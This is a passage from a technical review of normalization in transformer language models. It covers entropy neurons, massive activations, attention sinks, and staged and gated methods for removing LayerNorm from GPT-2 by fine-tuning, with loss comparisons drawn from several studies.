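This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the comparison covers only the neurons' output weights. A neuron's effect also depends on how strongly it fires, which post-training can change by altering any earlier layer. For example, the fine-tuned control of Baroni and colleagues had the same top three neurons as the original GPT-2 Medium, but ablating them had a smaller effect. Du and colleagues have shown that post-training largely keeps the same entropy neurons. Testing whether those neurons function differently afterward would require recording their activations or ablating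 them in the models before and after post-training.

### How much of a model's calibration they explain

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that tokens it gives a 70 percent chance turn up about 70 percent of the time. Entropy alone doesn't measure calibration, because raising entropy improves calibration only where the model is overconfident and worsens it elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 reduces the loss on confident mistakes and slightly increases it on correct predictions, as one would expect from a neuron that helps with calibration. But the ablations measured loss and entropy, so they give only indirect evidence about the size of any effect on calibration.

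The average effect seems modest. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest neurons together account for about 3 percent of the entropy, but the norm-free version is overconfident and has about 12 percent less entropy than the original. Some of this gap may come from fine-tuning. Some may also come from weaker entropy neurons, attention heads and earlier layers that write into the null space, since they all lose their influence on confidence when the final scale becomes constant. The 3 percent is therefore better read as a lower limit on the final scale's contribution.

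A similar test in GPT-2 Small came closer to explaining the gap. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control, its entropy fell to the level of the norm-free model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2 percent. Losing these neurons could explain the norm-free model's average confidence, but not its worse predictions. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence has more complex causes than losing these neurons.

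Entropy neurons are thus probably one of several ways models regulate confidence, with a small effect on most text and a large one in particular situations such as repetition. Their importance also varies between models, since their effect through the final scale is much weaker in Pythia and Gemma. A more direct test would fix the null-space part of the final residual vector at its average value and measure the change in calibration error. This would include every component that writes to the null space, whereas the existing experiments ablate at most a handful of neurons chosen for their weights.

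## Tokens with very large activations and the scale they set

An entropy neuron usually changes the final scale modestly. At a few tokens, however, a handful of coordinates in the residual stream are so large that they almost entirely determine the scale through most of the network. These values are called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes a common definition of one as a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

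These tokens are mostly the first token of a text and some delimiters, such as full stops and newlines. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, over 98 percent of the items developed massive activations there, but rarely at later positions.

In Sun and colleagues' explanation, the first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers treat it the same way in every prompt and turn it towards a direction that one or two early MLPs strongly amplify. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and end up in the same direction. The large values stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 MLPs and disappear in the thirty-first.

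### What the division does to these tokens

Write the stream at such a token as $m + f$, where $m$ holds the massive coordinates and $f$ holds all the others. RMSNorm, with its gain folded away, gives

$$\sqrt d\;\frac{m+f}{\sqrt{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert f\rVert^2}}$$

Suppose that three of 768 coordinates are 3,000, 1,000 and 500, and that the other 765 have size 1. The scale is about 116, whereas it would be 1 without the three large coordinates. Dividing by this scale reduces the large coordinates to 26.0, 8.7 and 4.3, and the others to 0.009. Any feature stored in those 765 coordinates reaches the next layer at less than 1 percent of its usual strength.

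The normalized vector is also nearly the same on every input. If another token has the same three large values but the opposite sign in all 765 other coordinates, the two normalized vectors are only 1 degree apart. The large values can differ in size, as long as their ratios stay the same. Sun and colleagues found that these ratios are almost fixed. In Llama 2 7B, the tokens' vectors pointed in various directions before the amplifying MLP and in nearly the same direction after it.

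### How this supports attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The constant vector makes this easy to learn because it gives the first token nearly the same key in every prompt, so a head can learn queries that reliably give that key a high score. The first token's value vector is also nearly constant. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so a head that attends to one adds little to the residual stream.

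For example, if a head scores the first token at 6 and twenty others at 1, the first token receives 88 percent of the attention. If one of the others is relevant and scores 9 instead, it receives 95 percent. The sink is a default that a good match can override, so a weight of 88 percent on the first token is weak evidence that the first token informs the prediction.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2 Small to the first position embedding. The first MLP turns this embedding into large values at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Key matrices in later layers map those coordinates onto a direction that matches the heads' query biases. A query bias is the same for every token, so it raises the first position's attention score whatever the current token is.

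In 300 short texts, tokens in the second half of each text placed 56 percent of their attention on the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11. Replacing the first position embedding with the second reduced that attention to 3 percent of its original value. Setting the query biases to zero reduced it to 45 percent of the original, and deleting the key weights that read the three massive coordinates reduced it to 65 percent.

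Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped the same three coordinates in the stream itself to zero or their median at every layer boundary. The table shows average attention to the first token when Li did this in three models, using each model's own massive coordinates.

| Model | Before clamping | After clamping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.547 | 0.550 |
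| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Oddly, removing the coordinates in GPT-2 Small had less effect than deleting the key weights that act on them. The scale may explain this difference. Deleting the key weights leaves the scale large, so everything else in the first token's key stays tiny. Clamping the coordinates in the residual stream shrinks the scale, which strengthens all the other features at that position, including any that mark it as the first. The two studies used different texts and averages, so testing this explanation would require clamping the coordinates while holding the scale fixed.

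Li attributes the different result in Llama to its RMSNorm and full rotary position encoding. The comparison can't establish this explanation, because the three models differ in size and training too. The clamp also raised the loss by at least 4.5 in every model, and the sample was only eight sequences.

### First tokens in a norm-free model

Baroni and colleagues measured the length of the first token's activation vector in three versions of GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 text sequences. In the two versions with normalization (the original and the fine-tuned control), the length jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at the attention layer in block 3. In the version without normalization, it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout.

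Attention sinks changed much less. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 percent in the original to 45.3 percent in the norm-free model, a drop of about 38 of 384 heads. The 95 percent intervals, 53.1 to 58.1 and 42.0 to 48.5, don't overlap. This measure can miss large changes, because a head that went from 90 percent to 31 percent would count as unchanged. Baroni and colleagues give no figure for the control, so fine-tuning alone could account for some of the drop.

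The training procedure complicates the question of why the first token became shorter. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty for uneven scales,

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is a token's scale at the final normalization and $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale of ordinary tokens. They left first tokens and end-of-text tokens out of the target $\hat\sigma$ but not out of the penalty, so training pushed the first token directly towards an ordinary length. This alone could have removed the jump. But they saw the same change in runs without the penalty, so replacing the division with a constant, which no longer corrects for a long first token, seems to be enough.

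Most sinks therefore don't need a first token with a very large norm, at least in a model that already had sinks when fine-tuning began. GPT-2's position embeddings and query biases can mark the first position without it. The experiment is weaker evidence about the original model, where the large norm may have supported sinks that the fine-tuned weights now produce in another way. It also can't show whether the large norm helped the sinks form.

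### Sinks as a cause of large activations

Heavy attention to the first token may also contribute to its large activations. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that when many later tokens attend to the first one, their training gradients flow back to it and add up. In the models they examined, the gradient at the first token's attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the other early tokens. Normalization divides this gradient by the scale as it flows back to the residual stream, so a longer vector reduces the excess gradient that reaches earlier layers while hardly changing the forward pass.

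To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with a modification that weakens gradients on the value path. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations were much smaller. A control that changed only the backward pass gave the same result. This is good evidence that gradients contribute to the large norms. The account also fits the GPT-2 Medium without layer normalization, where a large norm at the first token no longer reduces any gradient.

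McClendon and colleagues add that the protection depends on the token's overall scale. In their 51-million-parameter model, deleting the largest coordinate changed the scale by only about 5 percent, because many others were nearly as large. A few coordinates are clearly larger than the rest only in models trained for much longer, such as the released Pythia models.

### Changing the normalization before training

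Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different normalizations. Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to each layer's output, which limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream. The query-key variant applies the input normalization only to queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces the division with a tanh function applied to each coordinate separately, so no coordinate can shrink the others. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which one early position receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

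| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

These models kept their sinks after losing most of the large activations, much like the norm-free GPT-2 Medium. Conversely, when Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent while the largest activation rose to 38,470. They conclude that sinks and large activations usually appear together because of the standard architecture and training recipe, and that either can be suppressed without harming the model.

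Qiu and colleagues disagree about how much DynamicTanh harms performance. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it cut the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73 but raised the final loss from 1.964 to 2.216. The same increase in loss would have raised the perplexity of Sun and colleagues' model from 10.1 to about 13. Qiu and colleagues also tried keeping RMSNorm and clipping the residual stream. Training diverged when they clipped activations at 100, and clipping at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006.

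Learning rates may explain part of the conflicting results on DynamicTanh. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but plain DynamicTanh converged only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 as their standard rate, which would hide any advantage that RMSNorm has at high rates. The models also differed in size and data, so this explanation is a guess.

The two groups agree that a model has less need for large activations if it has another way to reduce signals. Sun and colleagues gave each head a gate that can reduce its output depending on the current token. The sink ratio fell to 6.4 percent and the largest activation to 186, with no change in perplexity. With a similar gate, Qiu and colleagues could clip the residual stream at 10 and increase the loss by only 0.003.

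### Large coordinates at ordinary tokens

Qiu and colleagues also describe residual sinks, which are fixed coordinates that stay large at nearly every token. These are separate from massive activations. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, which has learned parameters that take the place of attention sinks, has residual sinks but no massive activations.

Qiu and colleagues argue that models use these coordinates to control the size of everything else, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. Let $r$ be the large coordinate's share of the vector's length, and let $\kappa$ be the ratio of its gain to the largest gain $\gamma_{\max}$ (both in absolute value). The root mean square of the normalized output is then at most

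$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{1-r^2+\kappa^2r^2}$$

If $\kappa$ is close to zero, raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers this limit from 87 to 44 percent of $\gamma_{\max}$. The measured gains are consistent with this role. In one model, most gains were near 1, but the gain of the residual sink was as low as 0.004.

An analysis with cached scales would miss a residual sink, as it would entropy neurons, because the weights that read the sink's coordinate are almost zero once the gain is folded into them.

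The activation that sets the scale doesn't have to be large. Qiu and colleagues let a model multiply each coordinate by a learned weight before RMSNorm computed the scale. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 because the weights now amplified the coordinates, and the loss improved slightly. Searching a model for large activations could therefore miss this kind of rescaling.

### Why averages over positions mislead

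Suppose the first token in a text has an activation vector of length 3,600 and all the others have length 400, roughly as in GPT-2 Medium. Over 512 tokens, the average length is 406, which is close to the length of every token except the first. Over a 15-token prompt, the average is 613, more than 50 percent too large for the ordinary tokens. The first token distorts measures of spread even in long texts. The standard deviation over the 512 tokens is 141, although 511 of them have the same length.

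Mean ablation has a similar problem. If one coordinate is 3,000 at the first of 15 tokens and near zero at the rest, its average over positions is 200. Writing that average into an ordinary token with 768 coordinates of size 1 would make the token's scale about seven times larger. Layer normalization would then shrink all its other features by the same factor, and the experiment would seem to show that the ablated activation mattered.

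Circuit studies should therefore report scales and compute replacement values separately for these tokens. Heimersheim did this when removing normalization from GPT-2 Small, using a second constant for the first position and for end-of-text tokens. Identifying the affected tokens by their activations is safer than assuming a position, because McClendon and colleagues found that the sink isn't always at the first token. The coordinates also need to be located in each model, since three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds had no top-three coordinate in common. Deleting the first token from the prompt doesn't avoid the problem, because the next token becomes the first and will almost always develop massive activations too.

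## Removing normalization from a trained model by fine-tuning

A constant can replace the scale if the model's weights adapt to it through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Putting constants into all 25 normalization layers of GPT-2 Small at once broke the model, and further training didn't repair it. Heimersheim solved this by replacing the scale in stages. Later work extended the method to larger models and then simplified it.

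### One layer at a time in GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim first ran 16 prompts from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, through the model and averaged the scale at each normalization layer. The first token of each prompt went into a separate average because its scale is much larger. Heimersheim then trained the model for about 200 steps of 491,520 tokens each, with normalization still in place. After that, Heimersheim replaced the scale with its average in one layer, trained for a few steps, and moved on to the next.

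The first normalization in each block feeds the queries, keys and values. Heimersheim treated it as two layers, one for queries and keys and one for values, because the value path was more sensitive to a constant scale. That makes 37 replacements in total: 12 each for the MLPs, the queries and keys, and the values, plus the final normalization. The best of the five reported runs used this schedule:

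| Change | Training steps | Steps between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant scale before the MLPs | 200–420 | 20 |
| Constant scale before queries and keys | 440–660 | 20 |
| Constant scale before values | 680–1,010 | 30 |
| Constant scale in the final normalization | 1,040 | – |
| Drop the second constant for end-of-text tokens | 1,060 | – |
| Drop the second constant for first tokens | 1,160 | – |

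The second constant applied to first tokens in every layer, but to end-of-text tokens only on the value path. It eventually had to be removed, because a layer that divides different tokens by different numbers isn't a single fixed linear map. The loss jumped after many of the replacements, in some runs to about 20, and then came back down. A typical run of 1,000 steps used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one A100 GPU.

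Removing normalization more slowly helps only up to a point. In the fastest run, Heimersheim froze the scale in all 12 blocks at step 50. That model recovered, but its loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1. It probably recovered when the all-at-once replacement didn't because it still had its second constants until step 200 and its final normalization until step 300. The most gradual run made each replacement at a separate step and avoided large spikes, but its final loss was 3.006, slightly worse than the best run's 3.000.

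### What removal cost GPT-2 Small

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves a model's predictions on that dataset even if the model keeps its normalization. Heimersheim therefore also fine-tuned a control with normalization, using the same number of steps and learning-rate schedule as the best run. The table gives losses on two text datasets, where lower is better, and accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage.

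| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| Norm-free, best run | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

The norm-free model's loss was 0.034 higher than the control's on OpenWebText and 0.050 higher on The Pile. Its HellaSwag accuracy was half a percentage point below the control's 30.0 percent. (The paper's text attributes the 30.0 percent to the original model, but its results table lists it for the control.) The HellaSwag difference is weak evidence either way, because guessing would score 25 percent and half a point is roughly the sampling error of a single score on a test of about 10,000 questions.

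Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters at the same compute budget would produce a loss difference of 0.05. A company wouldn't accept that difference in a product, but it matters less if the goal is to understand any capable language model at all.

The choice of control affects the comparison as much as removing normalization does. Heimersheim trained two other controls at a constant learning rate, and their losses on The Pile were 2.880 and 2.905. Compared with the second, the norm-free model would appear slightly better than a model with normalization.

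Heimersheim stored the released models in the standard GPT-2 format, which has normalization layers built in. According to the *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the workaround is to set $\epsilon$ to $10^{12}$ and the gain to $10^6$. The scale $\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)+10^{12}}$ is then almost exactly $10^6$ for any realistic vector, and the gain cancels it. Analysis software may not account for this. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the blog post that accompanied the first release, tells TransformerLens users to set the normalization type to "None" after loading the model. Otherwise, the function that applies the cached scale to component outputs behaves incorrectly. In September 2024, the default model also changed from an earlier run, which had a loss of 2.926 on The Pile, to the best run, so experiments from before and after that date may have used different weights.

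### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues applied this method to larger models. It worked on GPT-2 Medium, but the gradients exploded on GPT-2 Large and XL. They fixed this with two main changes.

One change was to recompute each average during training and freeze it at the moment of replacement, instead of computing all the averages in advance. Every replacement and every training step alters the scales in later layers, so an average recorded at the start may be wrong several hundred steps later. If a layer's average scale has drifted from 10 to 12, switching to the old constant makes every normalized vector about 20 percent too long. For Small and Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the average over the current batch was good enough. For Large and XL, only a few sequences fit into memory at a time, and an unrepresentative group could yield a bad constant. They tried averaging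 over a sliding window of recent batches and finally used an exponential moving average, which gives older batches less weight.

The other change was to add the penalty on uneven scales described in the last section. If all tokens had the same scale, dividing by it would already be a fixed linear map on the model's own activations, and replacing the scale with a constant would change nothing. The penalty pushes the model towards this state before and during removal. Baroni and colleagues computed the penalty only at the final normalization, through which every token's residual stream passes. It fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, and adding it made the language-modelling loss much less spiky. They weighted it at 0.1 for Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL.

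The penalty also replaced the second constant. Baroni and colleagues found that a bug in the original code had kept the special treatment of first tokens from working correctly. Fixing the bug made removal smoother, but dropping the special treatment at the end of the run then almost always caused a spike from which the model didn't recover. Their published protocol uses one average for all tokens. The bug doesn't invalidate Heimersheim's results, because the finished models no longer used the special treatment.

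The new schedule is also much faster. For Small and Medium, Baroni and colleagues replaced the scale in one more layer every two steps for the MLPs and for queries and keys, and every three steps for values. They doubled these intervals for Large and XL.

| Model | Step of the last replacement | Total steps | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 104 | 300 | 157 million | 1.5 |
| Medium | 188 | 500 | 259 million | 3.5 |
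| Large | 534 | 600 | 310 million | 8 |
| XL | 722 | 800 | 413 million | 26 |

GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed only 2.6 times as many fine-tuning tokens. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the 2026 conference version of the work, takes this sublinear growth as a sign that removal could scale to larger models. Part of the effect comes from stopping the larger models sooner. Large and XL trained for fewer than 80 steps after their last replacement, compared with 196 for Small and 312 for Medium. The number of steps up to the last replacement grew about sevenfold from Small to XL, still less than the growth in parameters. Baroni and colleagues say they can't be confident in any scaling law based on only four models.

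### The value path is the fragile step

Baroni and colleagues replaced the scale before the MLPs first, and this caused the largest jumps in the loss. Replacing it on the attention paths caused only small jumps. But the runs that failed completely, because gradients exploded over several steps or all at once, did so most often during replacements on the value path. In some experiments, they could freeze the scale before all the MLPs together, or for all queries and keys together, but they always had to space out the value replacements.

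The structure of attention suggests a reason, though nobody seems to have tested it. An error in the scale of a query or key changes a head's attention weights, but the softmax still makes them sum to one, so the head outputs an average of value vectors. Nothing similar limits the size of the value vectors. If the first token's vector is nine times as long as the others, a constant scale makes its value vector about nine times too long. Many heads use that token as an attention sink, so the error would spread to nearly every later position. An MLP may also produce too large an output for a long vector, but it writes that output only at the token's own position. This would also explain why Heimersheim needed the special treatment of end-of-text tokens only for values.

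Even with the improved protocol, removal remained unreliable in the larger models. Baroni and colleagues had to spend considerable resources tuning the learning rate and batch size, and they found it useful to restart failed runs from saved checkpoints.

### Losses for all four sizes

Baroni and colleagues evaluated every model on OpenWebText, The Pile, and a filtered version of The Pile. They built the filtered version by discarding every sequence that contained a token found in The Pile but not in their copy of OpenWebText. The most common such tokens were the tab, a double line break, and the non-breaking space.

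| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 3.1006 | 2.8450 | 2.7899 |
| | Control | 3.0126 | 2.8511 | 2.8112 |
| | Norm-free | 3.0797 | 2.8852 | 2.8757 |
| Medium | Original | 2.8145 | 2.5163 | 2.5390 |
| | Control | 2.7390 | 2.5752 | 2.5724 |
| | Norm-free | 2.7642 | 2.6579 | 2.6352 |
| Large | Original | 2.6623 | 2.5320 | 2.4347 |
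| | Control | 2.6240 | 2.6233 | 2.5074 |
| | Norm-free | 2.6384 | 2.7504 | 2.5159 |
| XL | Original | 2.5567 | 2.4436 | 2.3739 |
| | Control | 2.4799 | 2.4673 | 2.3821 |
| | Norm-free | 2.5052 | 130.2197 | 2.3992 |

How much the norm-free models lose depends on the comparison. The next table subtracts each baseline's loss from the norm-free model's.

| Model | OpenWebText, against control | OpenWebText, against original | Filtered Pile, against control | Filtered Pile, against original |
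|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | −0.021 | +0.065 | +0.086 |
| Medium | +0.025 | −0.050 | +0.063 | +0.096 |
| Large | +0.014 | −0.024 | +0.009 | +0.081 |
| XL | +0.025 | −0.052 | +0.017 | +0.025 |

On OpenWebText, all four norm-free models beat the originals because they had just trained on that kind of text. On the filtered Pile, they are all worse than the originals, but fine-tuning accounts for much of the difference. This is clearest for GPT-2 Large, where the control, fine-tuned with its normalization intact, did 0.073 worse than the original, and removing normalization added only 0.009. The control is the right baseline for measuring the effect of removing normalization. The comparison with the original is more relevant to someone who wants to study a norm-free model in its place, because the changes due to fine-tuning matter there too.

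Baroni and colleagues highlight loss differences of 0.03 to 0.1, measured against the original models on the filtered Pile. Their blog post prints these differences in brackets beside the controls' losses, so its numbers don't appear to add up. For GPT-2 Large, it lists losses of 2.5074 and 2.5159, which differ by 0.0085, but gives the gap as 0.0812.

On the unfiltered Pile, the gap to the control grows with model size, from 0.034 in GPT-2 Small to 0.083 in Medium and 0.127 in Large. On the filtered Pile, the gap for Large is only 0.009. Most of Large's gap on the unfiltered Pile must therefore come from sequences containing tokens that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

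Baroni and colleagues expected longer training to close the gap, but it stayed roughly constant. Heimersheim's results on GPT-2 Small fit this. With a constant learning rate, a norm-free run of 1,000 steps was 0.025 behind its control on OpenWebText, and one of 2,450 steps was 0.032 behind a control trained for 2,000 steps. Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization brings a small, persistent benefit that fine-tuning can't make up for. The gap could also come partly from how they removed normalization, as results from a different method suggest.

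The faster schedule used about a quarter as many steps as Heimersheim's, and neither clearly produced a better GPT-2 Small. The faster schedule's gap to the control was about twice as large on OpenWebText (0.067 against 0.034) but smaller on The Pile (0.034 against 0.050).

### Three sequences with enormous losses

Norm-free GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130 on The Pile, far above the 10.8 from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, but it predicts almost all of the dataset normally. Its median loss per token is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original model, and the range of losses that covers 99.9 percent of tokens ends at 49, compared with 43.

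Three of the 10,000 sequences account for the entire increase of 128 in average loss. The evaluation covered about 10.2 million tokens, or around 1,000 per sequence, so the tokens in these three sequences must have an average loss of over 400,000. Baroni and colleagues report individual losses of up to 5 million.

One sequence is a court opinion with page breaks, another is Go source code, and the third is a blog post about a book. In each case, the first token with a loss above 50 was one the filter checks for (a page break, a tab or a double line break), and it directly followed a line break. Fine-tuning had never included these tokens without normalization.

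The loss sometimes became extreme only partway through a file. In the Go file, the first tab had a loss of 51, but the losses then fell and stayed mostly below 15 through the next function. Partway through the line that opens the `init` function, the loss jumped to about 600,000. After that, every token that Baroni and colleagues list had a loss in the thousands or higher, including common words in the comments.

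They describe the model as overconfident in these cases. A loss of 5 million requires the correct token's logit to be about 5 million below the highest one, so the final residual vector must have been extremely long. Normalization would have prevented this by resetting the vector's length before the unembedding. In the norm-free model, an unusually long vector at one position can affect all later positions through attention, and no later layer shrinks it. This probably explains why the losses stayed high until the end of the sequence.

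The average of 130 is therefore a very poor measure of how the model performs on most text. It still reflects a real weakness, because the original GPT-2 XL does not fail this way on the same sequences. Anyone using a norm-free model on code or unusually formatted text should check the losses of individual tokens before interpreting its activations.

### One gate for all layers

*Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) replaces the long sequence of removals with a single gradual one. Heimersheim had suggested, but only briefly explored, a similar method that blends the true scale with its average and slowly gives the average more weight.

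Their layer, TaperNorm, computes both the normalized vector and a linear substitute and mixes the two. For a LayerNorm model it is

$$\beta + g\;\gamma\odot\frac{Px}{\sigma} + (1-g)\;c\;\tilde\gamma\odot Px$$

where $Px$ is the vector with its mean subtracted, as before. The gate $g$ is one number shared by every layer and token. At $g = 1$ the layer is ordinary LayerNorm. At $g = 0$ no division remains, and one can fold the whole layer into the next weight matrix. Training starts with $g$ fixed at 1 and then lowers it to 0 along a cosine curve.

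Suppose a token has a scale of 20 and the substitute effectively divides by 10, so the substitute's output is twice as long as it should be. The mixture is 10 percent too long at $g = 0.9$, 50 percent too long at $g = 0.5$, and 100 percent too long only when the gate closes at $g = 0$. In the staged method, a layer goes from no error to the full error in one step. TaperNorm changes all the layers at once, but only slightly at each step, so the weights can adapt before errors compound from layer to layer.

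The constant $c$ should make the two branches agree as well as possible when the gate starts to close. Kanavalau and colleagues choose it by least squares. Write $a = \gamma\odot Px$ for the centred vector after the gain. The expected squared difference between the branches is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \frac{a}{\sigma} - c\,a\Big\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} - 2c\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\sigma} + c^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

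and setting its derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$c^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a\rVert^2/\sigma\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a\rVert^2\big]}$$

This is an average of $1/\sigma$ in which longer vectors count for more. If all entries of the gain are equal, $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$ (ignoring $\epsilon$), and the formula simplifies to $c^\star = \mathbb{E}[\sigma]/\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$. The staged method uses $1/\mathbb{E}[\sigma]$ instead.

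The two constants differ most when a few tokens have very large scales. With 511 tokens at a scale of 10 and a first token at 90, the average scale is 10.2, while the least-squares constant is equivalent to dividing by 11.4. Least squares makes the ordinary tokens' vectors 12 percent too short, compared with 1.5 percent for the plain average, but gives a smaller error at the first token. It is therefore not obviously better for the tokens most researchers care about. But $c$ is only a starting point. The substitute's gain $\tilde\gamma$ begins as a copy of $\gamma$ and keeps training, so fine-tuning can compensate for a poor $c$.

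Kanavalau and colleagues also changed the penalty's target. Baroni and colleagues use the average scale in the current batch, so the penalty is zero whenever all tokens have the same scale, however large. TaperNorm uses a fixed target, the average scale when the gate starts to close. This prevents the scale of the whole stream from drifting, which matters most when the final normalization is also removed, because that layer otherwise keeps the logits from growing.

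### The staged and gated methods compared

To compare the methods, Kanavalau and colleagues reused Baroni and colleagues' evaluation code, total number of steps and most of their fine-tuning settings. The gate closed between steps 25 and 100 in GPT-2 Small, 20 and 200 in Medium, 30 and 500 in Large, and 50 and 700 in XL. They tried one version that removes every normalization and one that keeps the final layer. Each cell below gives the increase in loss over the fine-tuned control, first on OpenWebText and then on the filtered Pile.

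| Model | Staged, all layers | Gated, all layers | Gated, final layer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 / +0.065 | +0.056 / +0.030 | +0.046 / +0.026 |
| Medium | +0.025 / +0.063 | +0.033 / +0.047 | +0.016 / +0.021 |
| Large | +0.014 / +0.009 | −0.001 / −0.026 | +0.004 / −0.016 |
| XL | +0.025 / +0.017 | +0.051 / +0.018 | +0.035 / +0.002 |

Among the fully norm-free models, the gated version of GPT-2 Small has a lower loss than the ungated version on OpenWebText, the filtered Pile and the unfiltered Pile (2.833 against 2.885 on the unfiltered Pile). The gated version of GPT-2 Medium is slightly worse on OpenWebText but better on the filtered Pile and the unfiltered Pile (2.625 against 2.658 on the latter). The gated version of GPT-2 Large is better on all three, with a loss of 2.654 against 2.750 on the unfiltered Pile.

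GPT-2 XL is the exception. The gated model's gap on OpenWebText is twice that of the staged model, and the two are level on the filtered Pile. But on the unfiltered Pile, the gated model's loss is 2.650, compared with 130 for the staged model. This is still 0.18 worse than the control, so the gated model also does worse on unfamiliar formatting, but apparently without the extreme failures. The fixed target may be the reason, because it directly penalizes long final vectors, although the gated model's fine-tuning text also contained none of the problematic tokens. The difference may also just be luck, since only three sequences out of 10,000 caused the extreme failures and another staged run might have avoided them.

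These comparisons can't support a ranking based on small differences. Kanavalau and colleagues report one result per setting with no measure of variation between runs, and they took the controls and the staged models from Baroni and colleagues instead of training their own. In GPT-2 Large, the norm-free model beats the control on the filtered Pile by 0.026. Its fine-tuning run probably damaged performance on other kinds of text less than the control's did, since both models are still worse than the original on that dataset. Removing normalization is unlikely to have made the model better at predicting text.

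The results weaken the idea that removing normalization raises loss by a fixed amount. In Small and Large, a different removal method with the same number of steps produced a smaller gap, so at least part of the gap in the staged models comes from the procedure. In Small, though, every method so far has produced a norm-free model with measurably higher loss on OpenWebText than the model with normalization.

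The gated method's more dependable advantage is that it is easier to use. It needs one schedule instead of 37 or more separate replacements, and Kanavalau and colleagues report that it required no significant tuning, whereas Baroni and colleagues had to tune the staged method heavily to extend it to the Large and XL models.

Removing normalization also works in a GPT-2-sized model that uses sparsemax attention. Sparsemax is a relative of softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Somani replaced all 25 normalizations in sequence over 3,400 fine-tuning steps, then trained for another 1,600, using about 1.3 billion tokens in all. The loss on OpenWebText was only 0.009 higher than the starting model's. This figure looks better than the others partly because the starting model had no extra training, so it isn't directly comparable with the gaps to fine-tuned controls.

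### RMSNorm models and larger models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version with all normalization removed of a pretrained language model that uses RMSNorm or has more parameters than GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). Baroni and colleagues added "Small" to their paper's title for the 2026 conference version. They had begun adapting their code to Pythia, which uses LayerNorm, but wrote in 2025 that they ran out of time. The slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list as an open question whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". This wording suggests some later success with Pythia, but the slides give no figures for it.

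Kanavalau and colleagues trained RMSNorm models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and closed the normalization gate over the course of training. With all normalization removed, the final loss was 0.8 to 1.8 percent higher than in ordinary models. The largest model had the smallest relative gap, with a loss of 1.287 compared with 1.277 for its ordinary counterpart. They repeated each setting with six random seeds and left one failed run out of the average for the fully norm-free 9-million-parameter model. These experiments show that RMSNorm itself is no obstacle to removing normalization, but the models had all of training to adapt and are far smaller than GPT-2 Small.

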